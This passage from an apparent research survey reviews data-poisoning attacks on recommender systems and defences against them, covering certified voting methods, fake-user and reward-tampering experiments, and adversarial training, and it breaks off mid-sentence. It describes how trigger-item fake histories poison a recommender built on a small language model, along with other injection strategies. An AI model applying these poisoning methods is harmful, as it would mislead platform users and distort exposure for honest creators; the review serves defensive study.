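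*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) certifies recommendation lists against fake users, who may rate any number of items in any way. It draws many random subsets of the users, trains a separate recommender on each, and recommends the *N* items they recommend most often. A small subset often contains no fake users, in which case they cannot affect the recommender trained on it. PORE guarantees that at least *r* of the *N* items on a user's list will stay there whatever up to *e* fake users do.

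In a simplified version of the argument, there are 1,000 genuine users, each recommender is trained on a subset of 100, and only subsets that include the user in question count. If the attacker adds one fake user, about 90% of these subsets remain clean. With five, 59% do. In the worst case, every contaminated recommender votes the way the attacker wants. With five fake users, an item that 90% of the clean recommenders support then keeps at least 0.59 × 90% = 53% of the vote, while an item with 10% support could rise to 0.59 × 10% + 41% = 47%, so the first item stays ahead. The order of two items is safe only if their support differs by more than 11 percentage points with one fake user, or by more than about 68 with five. Jia and colleagues find *r* for each user by solving an optimisation problem over the votes for all items. They estimate the votes from a limited number of trained recommenders,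 since training one for every possible subset would be infeasible.

Smaller subsets make the guarantee stronger. With 20 users in each, five fake users leave 91% of the subsets clean, and a lead of 10 points is enough. But a recommender trained on 20 people has little data to learn from. On three MovieLens datasets with no attack, Jia and colleagues report accuracy comparable to an ordinary recommender's, so the loss of accuracy need not be large at that scale.

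The PORE paper presents its method as a defence against attacks that make recommendations worse in general. The guarantee may not stop an attacker from promoting a particular video, because even if nine of the ten items on a list are certain to stay, the attacker's video can still be the tenth. The theorem holds for any chosen set of items, so in principle a platform could apply it to the whole catalogue except one suspicious video and try to prove that all ten places go to the others. That would require very strong support for the item in tenth place.

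COPA, by Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), applies voting to offline reinforcement learning. It divides the logged sessions into separate parts, trains one policy on each, and has the policies vote on the action in every state. Each fake session is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 60 of 100 policies choose one video and 30 choose the runner-up, 14 fake sessions cannot reverse the decision, since the vote would still be at least 46 to 44. However, with 100 policies, each learns from only a hundredth of the data.

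A certificate for one state doesn't cover a whole session, because a changed choice early on leads to states the user would not have reached otherwise. COPA therefore gives a second certificate, a lower limit on the total reward. Wu and colleagues compute this limit by searching through all the actions an attack of a given size could cause and all the states that could follow. They tested the method on games and a driving simulator, where an action leads to a known next state, but a recommender cannot list a user's possible reactions so easily.

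PORE and COPA both assume a fixed dataset. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, certify learners that update after every record, against an attacker who watches each update before choosing the next fake. They assume that each new record is fake with a fixed probability ε. The learner's current estimate θ is then the state of an MDP in which the attacker chooses the actions. Let ℓ(θ) be the attacker's gain when the estimate is θ. For any function λ, the attacker's long-run average gain cannot exceed

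$$\sup_{\theta,\,z}\ \Big(\mathbb E\left[\lambda(\theta')\right]+\ell(\theta)-\lambda(\theta)\Big)$$

where *z* is the fake record and θ′ the estimate after the update. The proof rests on the fact that, once the process has settled, λ neither rises nor falls on average. Adding its expected change therefore leaves the average gain as it was, and a good choice of λ cancels the terms that make the worst case hard to compute.

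Item B illustrates this with a learner that moves its estimate a fraction η of the way towards each new record, and an attacker who only wants the estimate to be high, so that ℓ(θ) = θ. With λ(θ) = θ/η, the terms in θ cancel, leaving ε*z* + (1 − ε)*m*, where *m* is the genuine click rate. If *m* = 5% and one record in eleven is fake, the largest possible value is 13.6%. The plain average reaches the same figure with 20 fakes among 220 records, so an attacker with this goal gains nothing by adapting. Adapting can help an attacker with other goals, and the same inequality covers those cases, but a suitable λ is harder to find.

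Bose and colleagues also use the certificate to tune the learner, by minimising its expected loss without an attack plus a chosen multiple of the certified loss under attack. This can trade accuracy without an attack for robustness to one. For example, adding a penalty that pulls the estimate towards zero half as strongly as the data pull on it lowers the certified limit for B from 13.6% to 9.1%, but also lowers the estimate without an attack from the correct 5% to 3.3%.

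So far the method gives computable certificates only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. The fixed probability ε is also a strong assumption for bought engagement, because a seller can deliver a thousand likes to a video within an hour, and nearly all of the video's new records during that hour are then fake.

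## Experiments: poisoned recommenders on logged and simulated data

Poisoning a live platform would deceive its users, so researchers mostly test attacks on recommenders they train themselves. The data come from simulated users or from public logs, such as MovieLens film ratings and Amazon product reviews.

### The usual design

In a typical test, the researchers train a recommender on the log and count how many users get a chosen item, often one it rarely recommends. They then add fake users or alter genuine records, train the recommender on the changed log, and count again.

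The usual measure of an attack's success is the hit ratio, the share of real users whose top *K* recommendations include the attacker's chosen item. A hit ratio means little without the size of the catalogue. If every list has 20 places and the catalogue has 10,000 items, the average item appears on 0.2% of lists. An attack that gets an obscure item onto 0.4% of lists gives it twice the average exposure, which is a real gain for a seller, but almost no users see the item.

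Papers usually state the size of the attack as a poisoning ratio. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the number of fake users divided by the number of users in the original log. Other papers use the fake share of all histories, which is nearly the same when the share is small.

Even when the poisoning ratio is low, most of an item's ratings can be fake. MovieLens-1M has about 6,000 users, so a ratio of 1% means 60 fake accounts. If ten real people have rated an obscure film and all 60 accounts rate it too, 86% of the film's ratings are fake. The averages in the theory sections depend on the fake share of an item's ratings.

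The attacker in these tests usually can't see inside the victim model, so the researchers plan the attack on a substitute model and then try it on others. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), for example, the researchers plan most of their attacks on a simple matrix model, and their victims include two more complex models that treat users and items as a network. The fake users amount to 1% of users, and each may interact with as many items as the average real user does. The researchers average the results over ten runs with different target items and different starting points for the fake users, which matters because some items are much easier to promote than others.

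A poisoning attack can work nearly as well when the attacker knows only part of the ratings. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, the hit ratio for random films on MovieLens-1M was 0.0092 with partial knowledge and 0.0099 with full knowledge.

### A news recommender with 20 articles

Ma and colleagues attacked a contextual bandit trained on a log from Yahoo!'s front page. For each visit, the log records the article displayed, whether the visitor clicked, and six numbers that describe the visitor. The researchers chose a period of just over three hours on 1 May 2009 during which the same 20 articles were available. They trained the bandit on the first 8,000 visits and used 163,667 others to see which articles it would pick.

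(These numbers don't add up to the 243,667 visits that Ma and colleagues give for the whole period. They would if the training set had 80,000 visits, and the shares below would then be a tenth as large. But the percentages in the paper fit 8,000.)

The attack again perturbs rewards and uses no fake accounts. Ma and colleagues imagine an attacker who gets into the website's back end at night, before the system updates its policy from the day's clicks.

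The researchers picked three types of visitor: the most common in the test data, one in between and the rarest. For each, they took the article the bandit rated worst and looked for a small set of changes to the clicks that would put it first. An exact search is hard because a click is either 0 or 1, so they let the rewards take any value between 0 and 1, solved that easier problem, and rounded the answer. They tried 10,000 rounding thresholds and kept the one that worked with the fewest changes. A better search might find smaller attacks.

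| Type of visitor targeted | Visits by this type in the test data | Rewards changed | Share of training visits | Test visits that got a different article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common | 5,508 | 82 | 1.0% | 53.9% |
| In between | 106 | 9 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| Rarest | 1 | 19 | 0.2% | 50.4% |

All three attacks succeeded. Each changed some non-clicks on the promoted article to clicks and did not alter the records of the other 19 articles.

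The attack changed only 82 of 8,000 rewards, but genuine clicks were rare. Ma and colleagues report the size of each attack relative to the genuine rewards, and those figures imply that the training log held about 250 clicks. The 82 false clicks therefore increased the total by about a third, and all of them went to one article. If the site displayed the 20 articles about equally often, each had around 400 visits and 12 or 13 genuine clicks. The attack then gave the promoted article a false click on about one visit in five.

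An attacker with fake accounts would need slightly more fake clicks than changed rewards. On plain averages, raising the article's click rate from 12 in 400 visits to 94 in 400 requires adding about 107 fake clicks, compared with changing 82 rewards. The accounts would also have to resemble the targeted visitors, because the changed rewards all came from visits similar to theirs.

The side effects were large. The attacks changed only the promoted article's weights, so whenever a visitor got a different article, the promoted one was either the replacement or the one replaced. The attack on the rarest type targeted a single visit but changed the choice in about 82,500. Changes on that scale help defenders notice the attack, but a publisher who only wanted readers would probably welcome the extra ones. The attack on the middle type was much more precise, but Ma and colleagues give no general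 rule for predicting which targets can be attacked that precisely.

Ma and colleagues also ran 100 simulated trials with five articles, and every attack succeeded. The median ratio of the overall size of the changes to the overall size of the rewards was about 26%. They conclude that the attacker needs to manipulate only about 26% of the rewards, but the ratio isn't the share of records changed. On the Yahoo! log, it was 57% for the attack that changed 1% of the records.

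### An attack on recommenders that plan ahead

*PARL* (2024) presents an attack on recommenders trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks to learn a policy over several steps. The attacker injects fake data, which is much closer to bought engagement than the intrusion in the Yahoo! experiment.

The attacker has to decide which items each fake account interacts with, and in what order. *PARL* treats this as a non-convex integer programming problem. "Integer" means that an account either interacts with an item or doesn't, with nothing in between. "Non-convex" means that a search which improves the attack at every step can still get stuck far from the best solution. With a catalogue of 3,000 items, an account that makes 20 choices has about 10^69 possible histories, which is far too many to try. *PARL* uses a three-phase procedure to find a good set of fake histories.

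The attack aims to raise the target item's rank while keeping the other items' ranks fixed. If this works, it avoids the kind of side effect that changed half of the choices on Yahoo!'s front page. Unlike many earlier attacks, it also arranges each fake user's items in an order that resembles the sequences of ordinary users.

The order of a fake account's interactions matters more when the target is a reinforcement-learning recommender, because the viewer's recent items are part of the state. An account with an implausible sequence produces rewards in states that real viewers never reach, and these rewards could affect real viewers only through features that those states share with ordinary ones. A realistic order should therefore make the attack more effective as well as harder to notice.

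*PARL* reports that the attack was effective on three real-world datasets and better concealed from detection techniques. Unlike results from attacks on ordinary recommenders, this is direct evidence that fabricated records can mislead a deep reinforcement learner. The concealment result is less general, because a platform that knew about the attack could look for it specifically.

*PARL*'s hit ratios are not directly comparable with those of other papers. *PARL* defines the hit ratio as the proportion of recommendations that lead to interactions, such as clicks or purchases, whereas Mao and colleagues count appearances on recommendation lists. An item can appear on many lists and get few clicks. A log recorded before the poisoning contains no user reactions to the poisoned system's recommendations, so an offline test has to infer those reactions from what users did at the time or from a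 simulated user.

Few experiments have yet attacked recommenders that use reinforcement learning, and in newer papers the attacker is still usually the one using it. Agate, Lo Re and colleagues, for instance, use a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to help build fake profiles in *Model-Agnostic Poisoning Attacks on Recommender Systems via PPO*, and their method doesn't depend on the kind of recommender it attacks. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues did attack reinforcement learners in their 2026 experiments, but those learners controlled simulated robots.

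### Attacks with very few accounts

A common objection to this literature is that earlier attacks typically needed fake users amounting to more than 1% of a platform's user base, or over 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. Mao and colleagues wanted to find out whether an attack could work with 0.1% or 0.05% (1,000 or 500 accounts).

Their attack, IndirectAD, promotes a target item through a second item. A target that is far from what users like is hard to promote directly, because the model barely links it to their tastes. The attacker therefore picks a "trigger" item that is easier to recommend to the same users, and builds fake profiles that contain both items. These profiles make the trigger more popular and train the model to predict that people who like the trigger also like the target. IndirectAD deliberately creates the kind of connection that, in the soundtrack example,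 spread false reward by accident to videos that shared a feature with the promoted one.

Mao and colleagues assume the attacker has part of the victim's training data but doesn't know its design. They consider this access realistic because companies such as Amazon have published some of their training data. They tested the attack on four public datasets and three victim recommenders, none of which used reinforcement learning. One was a matrix model called WRMF, which describes each user and item by a short list of numbers and predicts interest from how well the two lists match. The other two were neural networks that learn to reconstruct records of past interactions.

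On Amazon book data with the matrix model, the attack put the target item on the top-20 lists of 1.1429% of targeted users at a poisoning ratio of 0.1%, and 0.3810% at a ratio of 0.05%. The most comparable earlier attack scored zero at both ratios. The percentages match 6 and 2 hits among 525 users, so they may be based on very few hits.

Dividing the hit ratio by the poisoning ratio gives a rough measure of how many real users each fake account reaches. If the attacker targets the whole user base, each fake account reaches about 11 real users at a poisoning ratio of 0.1% and about eight at 0.05%. The deep-learning attack on MovieLens-1M that needed 5% fake users reached one real user for every five fake accounts. The gap is about fiftyfold, though the comparison is crude because the datasets and victim recommenders differ.

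That improvement weakens the objection about account numbers, but the attack is still not powerful, because more than 98% of the targeted users never saw the item on their lists. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that profiles which repeatedly pair the same two items can leave a visible pattern in the data.

### Recommenders that generate their suggestions

Some newer recommenders work like language models. They give each item a code made of a few tokens, read the codes of the items in a user's history, and generate the code of the next item one token at a time. Kuaishou's OneRec is a well-known example.

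In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested whether fake histories could poison such a system. They built the victim on a small language model with about 1.5 billion parameters and trained it on two sets of Amazon reviews and the MicroLens short-video records. Their attacker adds fake histories to make a target item appear after a particular trigger item. For example, a seller might want to reach everyone who has just looked at a popular product.

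The first experiment compared two attacks in which 1% of the training histories were fake. In one, each fake history consisted of random items followed by the target. In the other, the trigger came immediately before the target. Every test history ended with the trigger. The table gives the resulting rise in the share of test histories for which the target appeared in the top ten.

| Dataset | Fakes without the trigger | Fakes with the trigger |
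|---|---|---|
| Amazon industrial and scientific products | 0.1 points | 43.3 points |
| Amazon office products | 0.0 points | 33.5 points |
| MicroLens short videos | 1.3 points | 9.8 points |

Both versions used the same proportion of fakes, so the difference comes from where in the history the false signal appears. Suppose the log has 50,000 histories and 300 of them continue past the trigger. Adding 500 fakes that go from the trigger to the target makes the target the next item in 500 of 800 cases, or 62.5%. If each of the 500 fakes instead puts the target after a different random item, the target becomes a rare continuation of hundreds of items, and the model is unlikely to predict it after any of them.

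The result fits the theory of multi-step learners, where false reward changes a choice only in the states it affects. It also suggests that the total number of fake likes a video receives may be a poor guide to the damage they do, at least in a system whose recommendations depend heavily on what the viewer has just watched.

The 43-point rise applies only to people whose latest interaction was with the trigger. If they make up 1% of users at a given moment, the attack adds the target to about 0.4% of all lists. A more popular trigger reaches more users, and Zhang, Duan and colleagues use popular items as triggers by default. But a popular trigger also appears in more genuine histories, which dilute the fake ones. The rise was much smaller for short videos, the data closest to an engagement feed.

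The full attack also chooses the items that come before the trigger. It favours common items after which the recommender already tends to suggest the trigger. This raised hits by up to 16.3 percentage points more than competing attacks did, while recommendations for histories without the trigger stayed about as good as before. Monitoring based on overall accuracy would therefore probably miss the attack.

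To choose those items, the attacker sends the recommender arbitrary histories and reads the suggestions it returns. An ordinary user may not have this access. Some companies sell recommendation services that work this way, but on a video app an outsider would have to build each history with a real account, much as the "spy users" in *DRLAttack* do.

The victim recommender in these experiments learns to predict the next item from users' histories. OneRec's reward model adds a second stage, which could weaken or strengthen the attack. If genuine viewers in the reward model's training data disliked the target item, its low predicted reward should reduce how often it is recommended. If the same fake accounts also liked and shared the target, they would have corrupted both stages.

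### From a retrained model to a working platform

All the hit ratios that count appearances measure the recommender just after retraining, before real users' reactions can correct it as they did in the bandit examples.

If the Yahoo! article with 82 false clicks again started with 12 genuine clicks in 400 visits, its click rate after the attack is 23.5%. If the bandit then shows it to 80,000 genuine visitors and 3% of them click, the log at the next update holds 2,494 clicks in 80,400 visits, or 3.1%, and the false advantage has almost disappeared. That might not matter to an attacker if the article was only going to spend a few hours on the front page, but it would matter a great deal to one who wanted to promote a product for months.

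Real users' reactions to the promoted item could also help the attacker. If users like the item, their clicks will keep it in the recommendations after the fake engagement has stopped having any effect. An offline test gives the same hit ratio whether or not users like the item.

Simulations can include this later learning, as the MovieLens bandit tests by Zeng and colleagues do, but researchers then have to decide how the simulated users behave. If a simulated viewer clicks with a fixed probability, neither boredom nor a video's like count affects what they watch. Public logs record how real users behaved, but only in response to what the old recommender showed them. To study later learning and real behaviour together, researchers would need a platform willing to run a controlled attack on part of its traffic.

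Platforms also remove some fake engagement before training. Researchers sometimes test attacks against a filter, and the attack in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* stayed effective against one based on rating scores. A real platform can also see which device and internet address an account uses, and Mao and colleagues note that many sites limit how many accounts one device can register. They say their experiments test what poisoned data do at a low budget and don't attempt a complete attack against a platform's defences. If a platform caught nine out of ten fake accounts before training, an attacker who needed 500 working accounts would have to create 5,000.

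Filters and rate limits also make it harder to plan an attack. Zhang and colleagues trained LOKI on a local simulator because platforms generally restrict how often an outsider can get feedback. An attacker who relies on a simulator doesn't know how closely it matches the real system, and may use up the whole attack budget before finding out.

It is also hard to tell from a poisoning ratio how much fake engagement an attack would need on a large platform, because these tests don't show whether the attacker needs a fixed share of the users or only a fixed number of records about one item. Researchers could find out by keeping the number of fake accounts fixed while they enlarge the log. That would be more useful for judging the danger to large platforms than testing another attack at a slightly lower ratio.

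## Experiments: adversarial training against poisoned data

Most recommenders in the attack tests trained on their logs in the ordinary way. Adversarial training changes this step by exposing the model to worst-case disturbances or simulated attacks, so that it learns to perform well despite them. The version that *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (2020) gives as its main example for recommenders disturbs the model's own parameters. It looks for the parameters θ that minimise

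$$L(\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta+\Delta)$$

where *L* is the ordinary training loss, which measures how badly the model fits the log. Δ is a disturbance added to the parameters, ε limits its size, and λ sets how much the disturbed loss counts. *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) describes this as a game. One player picks the disturbance that damages the fit most, and the other picks parameters that fit the log well anyway.

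Adversarial training might help against fake engagement because fake users can affect recommendations only by changing what the model learns. A model that tolerates errors in its parameters should therefore tolerate some fake users.

### One training step

He, He, Du and Chua introduced adversarial training to recommenders in 2018 as adversarial personalized ranking. It builds on a common training method that takes a user, an item she interacted with and a random item she didn't, and adjusts the model to score the first item higher. A matrix model keeps a short list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user and each item, and the score is the dot product of the user's and the item's embeddings. If the first item's score exceeds the second's by *s*, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$.

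Suppose each embedding is a single number: 1 for the user, 0.5 for a video she liked and 0.3 for another video. The liked video leads by 0.2, and the loss is 0.598. One step of adversarial training with ε = 0.1 and λ = 1 then goes as follows:

1. The training program works out which way to move each embedding to raise the loss fastest, and moves each one by 0.1. The user's embedding becomes 0.9 and both videos' become 0.4. The lead is gone and the loss is 0.693.
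2. It calculates the correction that would reduce the loss at the original values and the correction that would reduce it at the disturbed values.
3. It discards the disturbance and applies both corrections to the original embeddings. With a learning rate of 0.1, the liked video moves to 0.59, the other to 0.21 and the user to 1.009, so the lead grows to 0.38. An ordinary step would have raised it to 0.29.

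If the like came from a bot, the training step would be exactly the same, and the model would learn to rank the promoted video further ahead for that account. Any protection has to come from the combined effect of many such steps over the whole log.

Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues (2021) summarise the original results in *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality*. Worst-case disturbances cut ranking accuracy by 26.3% in an ordinary matrix model but by only 2.9% in an adversarially trained one. Those disturbances changed the parameters directly, which nobody can do with fake accounts, so the 2.9% figure is little guide to how well the method resists bought likes. With no disturbance, the adversarially trained model was 11% more accurate than the ordinary one. By 2021, more than 15 papers had built the method into new recommenders.

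### Other methods with the same name

*Fight Fire with Fire* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2021) proposed Adversarial Poisoning Training, in which the defender adds fake users to the training data. The defender chooses users that lower the recommender's training loss, whereas an attacker chooses them to promote an item. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) cites the paper among studies that found adversarial training made recommenders more robust to poisoning.

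Training with invented users comes closer to the real threat than disturbing parameters does, because it works with whole user records. But a poisoned log can mislead the defender about which invented users would help. Item B, for example, has a true click rate of 5% but an average of 13.6% after 20 fake clicks. The platform could restore the average to 5% by inventing 380 showings without a click, but if it knew this was needed, it could delete the 20 fakes instead. A platform that judges the model only by how well it fits the poisoned log would take 13.6% to be correct.

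Adversarial training can also mean training a generator against a discriminator. The generator produces artificial user histories, the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. A platform can then use the generator as a simulated user to test policies. Adversarial training makes the simulation more realistic but isn't a defence by itself. If bots produced 5% of the histories in the log, a perfect generator would produce bot-like histories 5% of the time.

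### Different disturbances for different users

Adversarial personalized ranking uses the same ε for everyone. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, argue against this because an attack usually affects only a minority of users. A large ε can make recommendations worse for everyone else, while a small one gives the vulnerable users too little protection.

The researchers attacked recommenders trained on Gowalla, a log of the places people checked in to, to find out which users are vulnerable. At ten points during training, they recorded which users had one of the attacker's items in their top 50 recommendations. Most users never had one, and almost none had one at all ten points. Users whose histories the model fitted closely were more likely to be affected. The researchers' explanation is that a model that fits a user closely has learned indirect links between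 that user's history and other items, including the links that fake users create.

Vulnerability-aware Adversarial Training (VAT) is meant to give larger disturbances to closely fitted users, who have low loss, but the printed formula does the opposite. A user whose loss is half the average gets 12% of the maximum disturbance, while a user whose loss is one and a half times the average gets 88%. This may only be a misprint, but if the code follows the formula, the method's results don't support the paper's explanation.

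PamaCF, the method that Zhang, Cao and colleagues propose, uses the length of each user's embedding instead. With *m* as the average length, a user with embedding *u* gets a disturbance of size

$$\frac{\rho}{1+e^{-(\|u\|-m)/m}}$$

where ρ is the same for everybody. A user with an embedding of average length gets half of ρ, and one with an embedding twice as long gets 73%. The researchers prove that a user with a longer embedding can take a larger disturbance before it starts to do harm. When they tried a range of sizes on five users, the recommendations improved up to a limit that differed from user to user, and got much worse beyond it.

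### Results against fake users

Both papers tested their methods on Gowalla, Yelp business reviews and the MIND news log. Fake users made up 1% of users and promoted five items that were in nobody's top 50 before the attack. The random and bandwagon attacks follow early shilling methods, while the DP and Rev attacks use optimisation to choose which other items the fake users interact with. The table shows the top-50 hit ratio in per cent for a matrix model, averaged over the five targets.

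| Dataset and attack | No defence | Adversarial personalized ranking | VAT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, random | 0.148 | 0.201 | 0.121 | 0.070 |
| Gowalla, bandwagon | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.101 | 0.064 |
| Gowalla, DP | 0.201 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.021 |
| Gowalla, Rev | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.103 | 0.079 |
| Yelp, random | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Yelp, bandwagon | 0.073 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
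| Yelp, DP | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.142 | 0.135 |
| Yelp, Rev | 0.153 | 0.098 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| MIND, random | 0.032 | 0.083 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| MIND, bandwagon | 0.169 | 0.068 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| MIND, DP | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

(The Rev attack needed too much memory to run on MIND.)

PamaCF reduced the success of every attack by at least 39%. Adversarial personalized ranking had mixed results. In four of the eleven rows, the attack succeeded more often with it than with no defence, although the difference exceeded the variation between runs only for the random attack on MIND. On a neural recommender trained on Gowalla, adversarial personalized ranking roughly doubled the success of the Rev attack, from 0.210% to 0.426%.

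For each attack, Zhang, Cao and colleagues also compare PamaCF with the best alternative, which was sometimes no defence at all. They give the average improvement as 44.92% in one place and 49.92% in another. The improvements in the eleven rows above average about 49%.

These attacks were weak even without a defence. Gowalla has 40,981 places, so the average place is in the top 50 of 0.12% of users. The undefended attacks raised their targets from zero to between one and two times that share. The best of them put a target in the top 50 of 0.246% of users, or about 73 of 29,858, and PamaCF cut that to about 24. The strongest undefended attack in either paper was the Rev attack on LightGCN trained on the Yelp data. LightGCN is a recommender that treats users and items as a network. The attack reached 1.761% of users, and VAT cut that to 0.927%, which is still nearly 300 people for each target.

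Adversarial training also made recommendations more accurate when there was no attack. On Gowalla, the matrix model's top 20 recommendations included 11.35% of users' held-out places without adversarial training, 13.06% with adversarial personalized ranking, 13.42% with VAT and 13.48% with PamaCF. PamaCF raised the same measure from 3.76% to 4.18% on Yelp and from 1.20% to 1.30% on MIND. Zhang, Sun and colleagues suggest that disturbances correct overfitting, where a model fits chance details of its training data. The results on Gowalla are consistent with this. PamaCF's relative gain there was 19% for the matrix model but only 5% for LightGCN, so much of the improvement may come from fixing a weakness of the simpler model.

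The method in *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* raised the matrix model's accuracy on Gowalla to 13.20%, but all four attacks succeeded more often than with no defence. The DP attack's success rose from 0.201% to 0.303%, well beyond the variation between runs. A platform that chose its training method by accuracy alone could therefore make itself easier to attack with fake users.

The VAT and PamaCF papers have the same six authors and largely the same baseline figures, so neither is an independent check on the other.

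### Why small disturbances are different from false rewards

A model that tolerates errors in its parameters does not necessarily tolerate fake users. Adversarial training protects the model against small deviations from the parameters that best fit the log, but fake engagement changes which parameters fit best.

Item B shows this in the simplest case. If the model estimates a click rate θ by minimising squared error, its loss is (θ − 0.136)² plus a constant, because the poisoned average is 13.6%. The worst disturbance of size ε pushes the estimate further from 13.6%, so the squared term becomes (|θ − 0.136| + ε)². Both expressions are smallest at θ = 0.136, so adversarial training still gives the poisoned average, whatever values the platform chooses for ε and λ.

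Theoretical results on learners that keep learning support the same conclusion. If an environment is attackable, as Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues define the term, their attack works on every learner whose regret grows sublinearly. Hardening such a learner against small disturbances therefore doesn't protect it from the attack if its regret stays sublinear.

Disturbances do more in an embedding model than in the one-number example. Each score is a product of two embeddings, so a disturbance can erase a link between a user and an item unless the link is strong. This probably explains why PamaCF works as well as it does against fake users when they make up only 1% of the total. If so, the protection should weaken as fakes add more support to the false link. The main results in both papers use the 1% budget, so they can't show how quickly the protection weakens.

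Zhang, Cao and colleagues reply with a theoretical analysis of a simplified recommender with one item, which each user either likes (*r* = 1) or dislikes (*r* = −1). The embeddings of users who like the item scatter around one vector, and those of users who dislike it scatter around the opposite vector. The item's embedding *v* starts as the average of the users' embeddings, with the signs reversed for those who dislike it. Fake users shift that average. The model predicts that a user likes the item if the dot product of the user's embedding *u* and *v* is positive.

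They prove that, after any number of ordinary passes through the data, one adversarial pass makes a wrong prediction for a genuine user less likely than another ordinary pass would. This holds with or without fake users, provided the disturbance is not too large and the scatter is small. Within that limit, larger disturbances also improve the bounds on how much the error falls.

The update for a single user shows where the advantage comes from. With a learning rate η, an ordinary pass changes her embedding from *u* to *u* + η*rv*. From their formulas, an adversarial pass changes it to

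$$\left(1-\frac{\eta\lambda\epsilon}{\|u\|}\right)u+\eta(1+\lambda)\,r\,v$$

This shrinks the old embedding and lengthens the step towards the correct answer. With η = 0.1 and λ, ε and the length of *u* all equal to 1, the result is 0.9*u* + 0.2*rv*. An ordinary pass with a learning rate 2.2 times as high would point the user's embedding in the same direction, and for a given *v* the prediction depends only on that direction. In this model, then, adversarial training helps the user's embedding in the same way as a longer ordinary step.

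The theorem therefore shows faster progress per pass, but not that a fully trained model ends up more resistant to fake users. Longer embeddings can always lower the simplified loss, so it has no minimum and there is no fully trained model to compare. Zhang, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends on the simplified model's assumptions and say they plan to relax them.

The proof also measures robustness by how often the model gets genuine users' tastes wrong, on the grounds that every attack increases such errors. But an attack can promote an item while hardly changing accuracy, because a list of fifty with one unwanted item still has room for nearly all the good ones. On Gowalla, the bandwagon attack put the target items on lists where they had never appeared, yet lowered the matrix model's accuracy only from 11.35% to 11.24%.

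### Harm to niche items

Anelli and colleagues found that adversarial personalized ranking can make a recommender favour popular items. Training pushes an item's score up when the item appears in a user's history, and down when the program randomly draws it as an item the user didn't choose. Popular items appear in many histories but are about as likely as any other item to be drawn. In the study's Amazon reviews, the most popular 20% of products received 57% of the feedback, so they got about 57% of the upward pushes and only about 20% of the downward ones.

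In ordinary training, this imbalance soon loses most of its effect because the updates for a pair become tiny once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin. On the Amazon data, over 85% of pairs had updates below 1% of full strength after a few passes. Adversarial training keeps the updates strong because the perturbations keep shrinking the margins. Even after 100 adversarial passes, fewer than 10% of pairs had adversarial updates below 10% of full strength, so the advantage of popular items kept growing.

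Each user's list had 50 places. The changes on the Amazon data were:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of products that appeared on at least one list | 99.37% | 90.58% |
| Average popularity of recommended products | 106.59 | 131.30 |
| Places on each list for the less popular 80% of products | 17.7 | 14.1 |

Ordinary training left about 16 of the 2,549 products off every user's list, while adversarial training left off about 240. Adversarial training also raised accuracy by 2 to 5%, depending on the measure. On a small MovieLens dataset with denser ratings, accuracy also rose but popularity bias hardly changed. The experiments covered only two datasets and one kind of recommender. The adversarial model also trained for 100 more passes than the ordinary one, although ordinary training had nearly stopped changing the model by then.

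This result makes the tests against fake users harder to interpret, because most of them promoted items that were in nobody's top 50. If adversarial training pushes all obscure items down, part of the drop in attackers' success comes from a change that also hurts honest niche creators. To separate this effect from resistance to attacks, researchers would need to report how often users are still shown obscure items they really like. Both 2024 papers also tested attacks promoting popular items on Gowalla, and their methods still did better than the best alternative, so general suppression of obscure items can't fully explain their results.

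### Attackers who respond, and the cost of training

Adversarial training with disturbed parameters doesn't use examples of attacks, so the defence hadn't been trained on any of the attacks in the table. A detector trained on one kind of attack, by contrast, may miss another. The attacker usually didn't know about the defence, which made the defender's task easier.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tried an adaptive version of the DP attack, and say that VAT performs better against it than against the ordinary version. If they mean that the adaptive attack succeeded less often, the reason is probably more that the attack was weak than that VAT was strong. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the original fakes, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well as the ordinary one. They did not adapt the Rev attack, because it depends too closely on the recommender's loss function.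 Rev was also the strongest attack against the undefended matrix model on Gowalla.

Attackers can also use the defenders' mathematics. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* draws on research into worst-case changes to a model's parameters, and it cites both 2024 defences. Fake engagement that still works when the victim model's parameters change would be a demanding test for a defence that trains on such changes.

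The defender could respond with stronger disturbances. Adversarial personalized ranking takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss fastest, which finds the worst case only if the loss is linear. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) builds the disturbance over several steps. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary update, so one-step adversarial training roughly doubles the computation of ordinary training, and a ten-step version would multiply it by about eleven.

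The doubling was manageable in these experiments. Zhang, Cao and colleagues ran most defences in several hours on a single gaming graphics card. Planning the optimised attacks took longer, even on a more powerful card, with the DP attack on MIND taking up to several days. The doubling would be a much greater burden for a platform that constantly retrains on billions of records.

### Recommenders that use reinforcement learning

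Adversarial training of reinforcement learners usually means something other than training against poisoned data. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on these learners by whether they target the environment, observations, rewards, actions or policy. A defence against one kind of attack may not help against the others.

To defend against false observations, the trainer lets an adversary slightly alter each state *s* before the policy π sees it, and looks for the policy that does best under the worst alterations:

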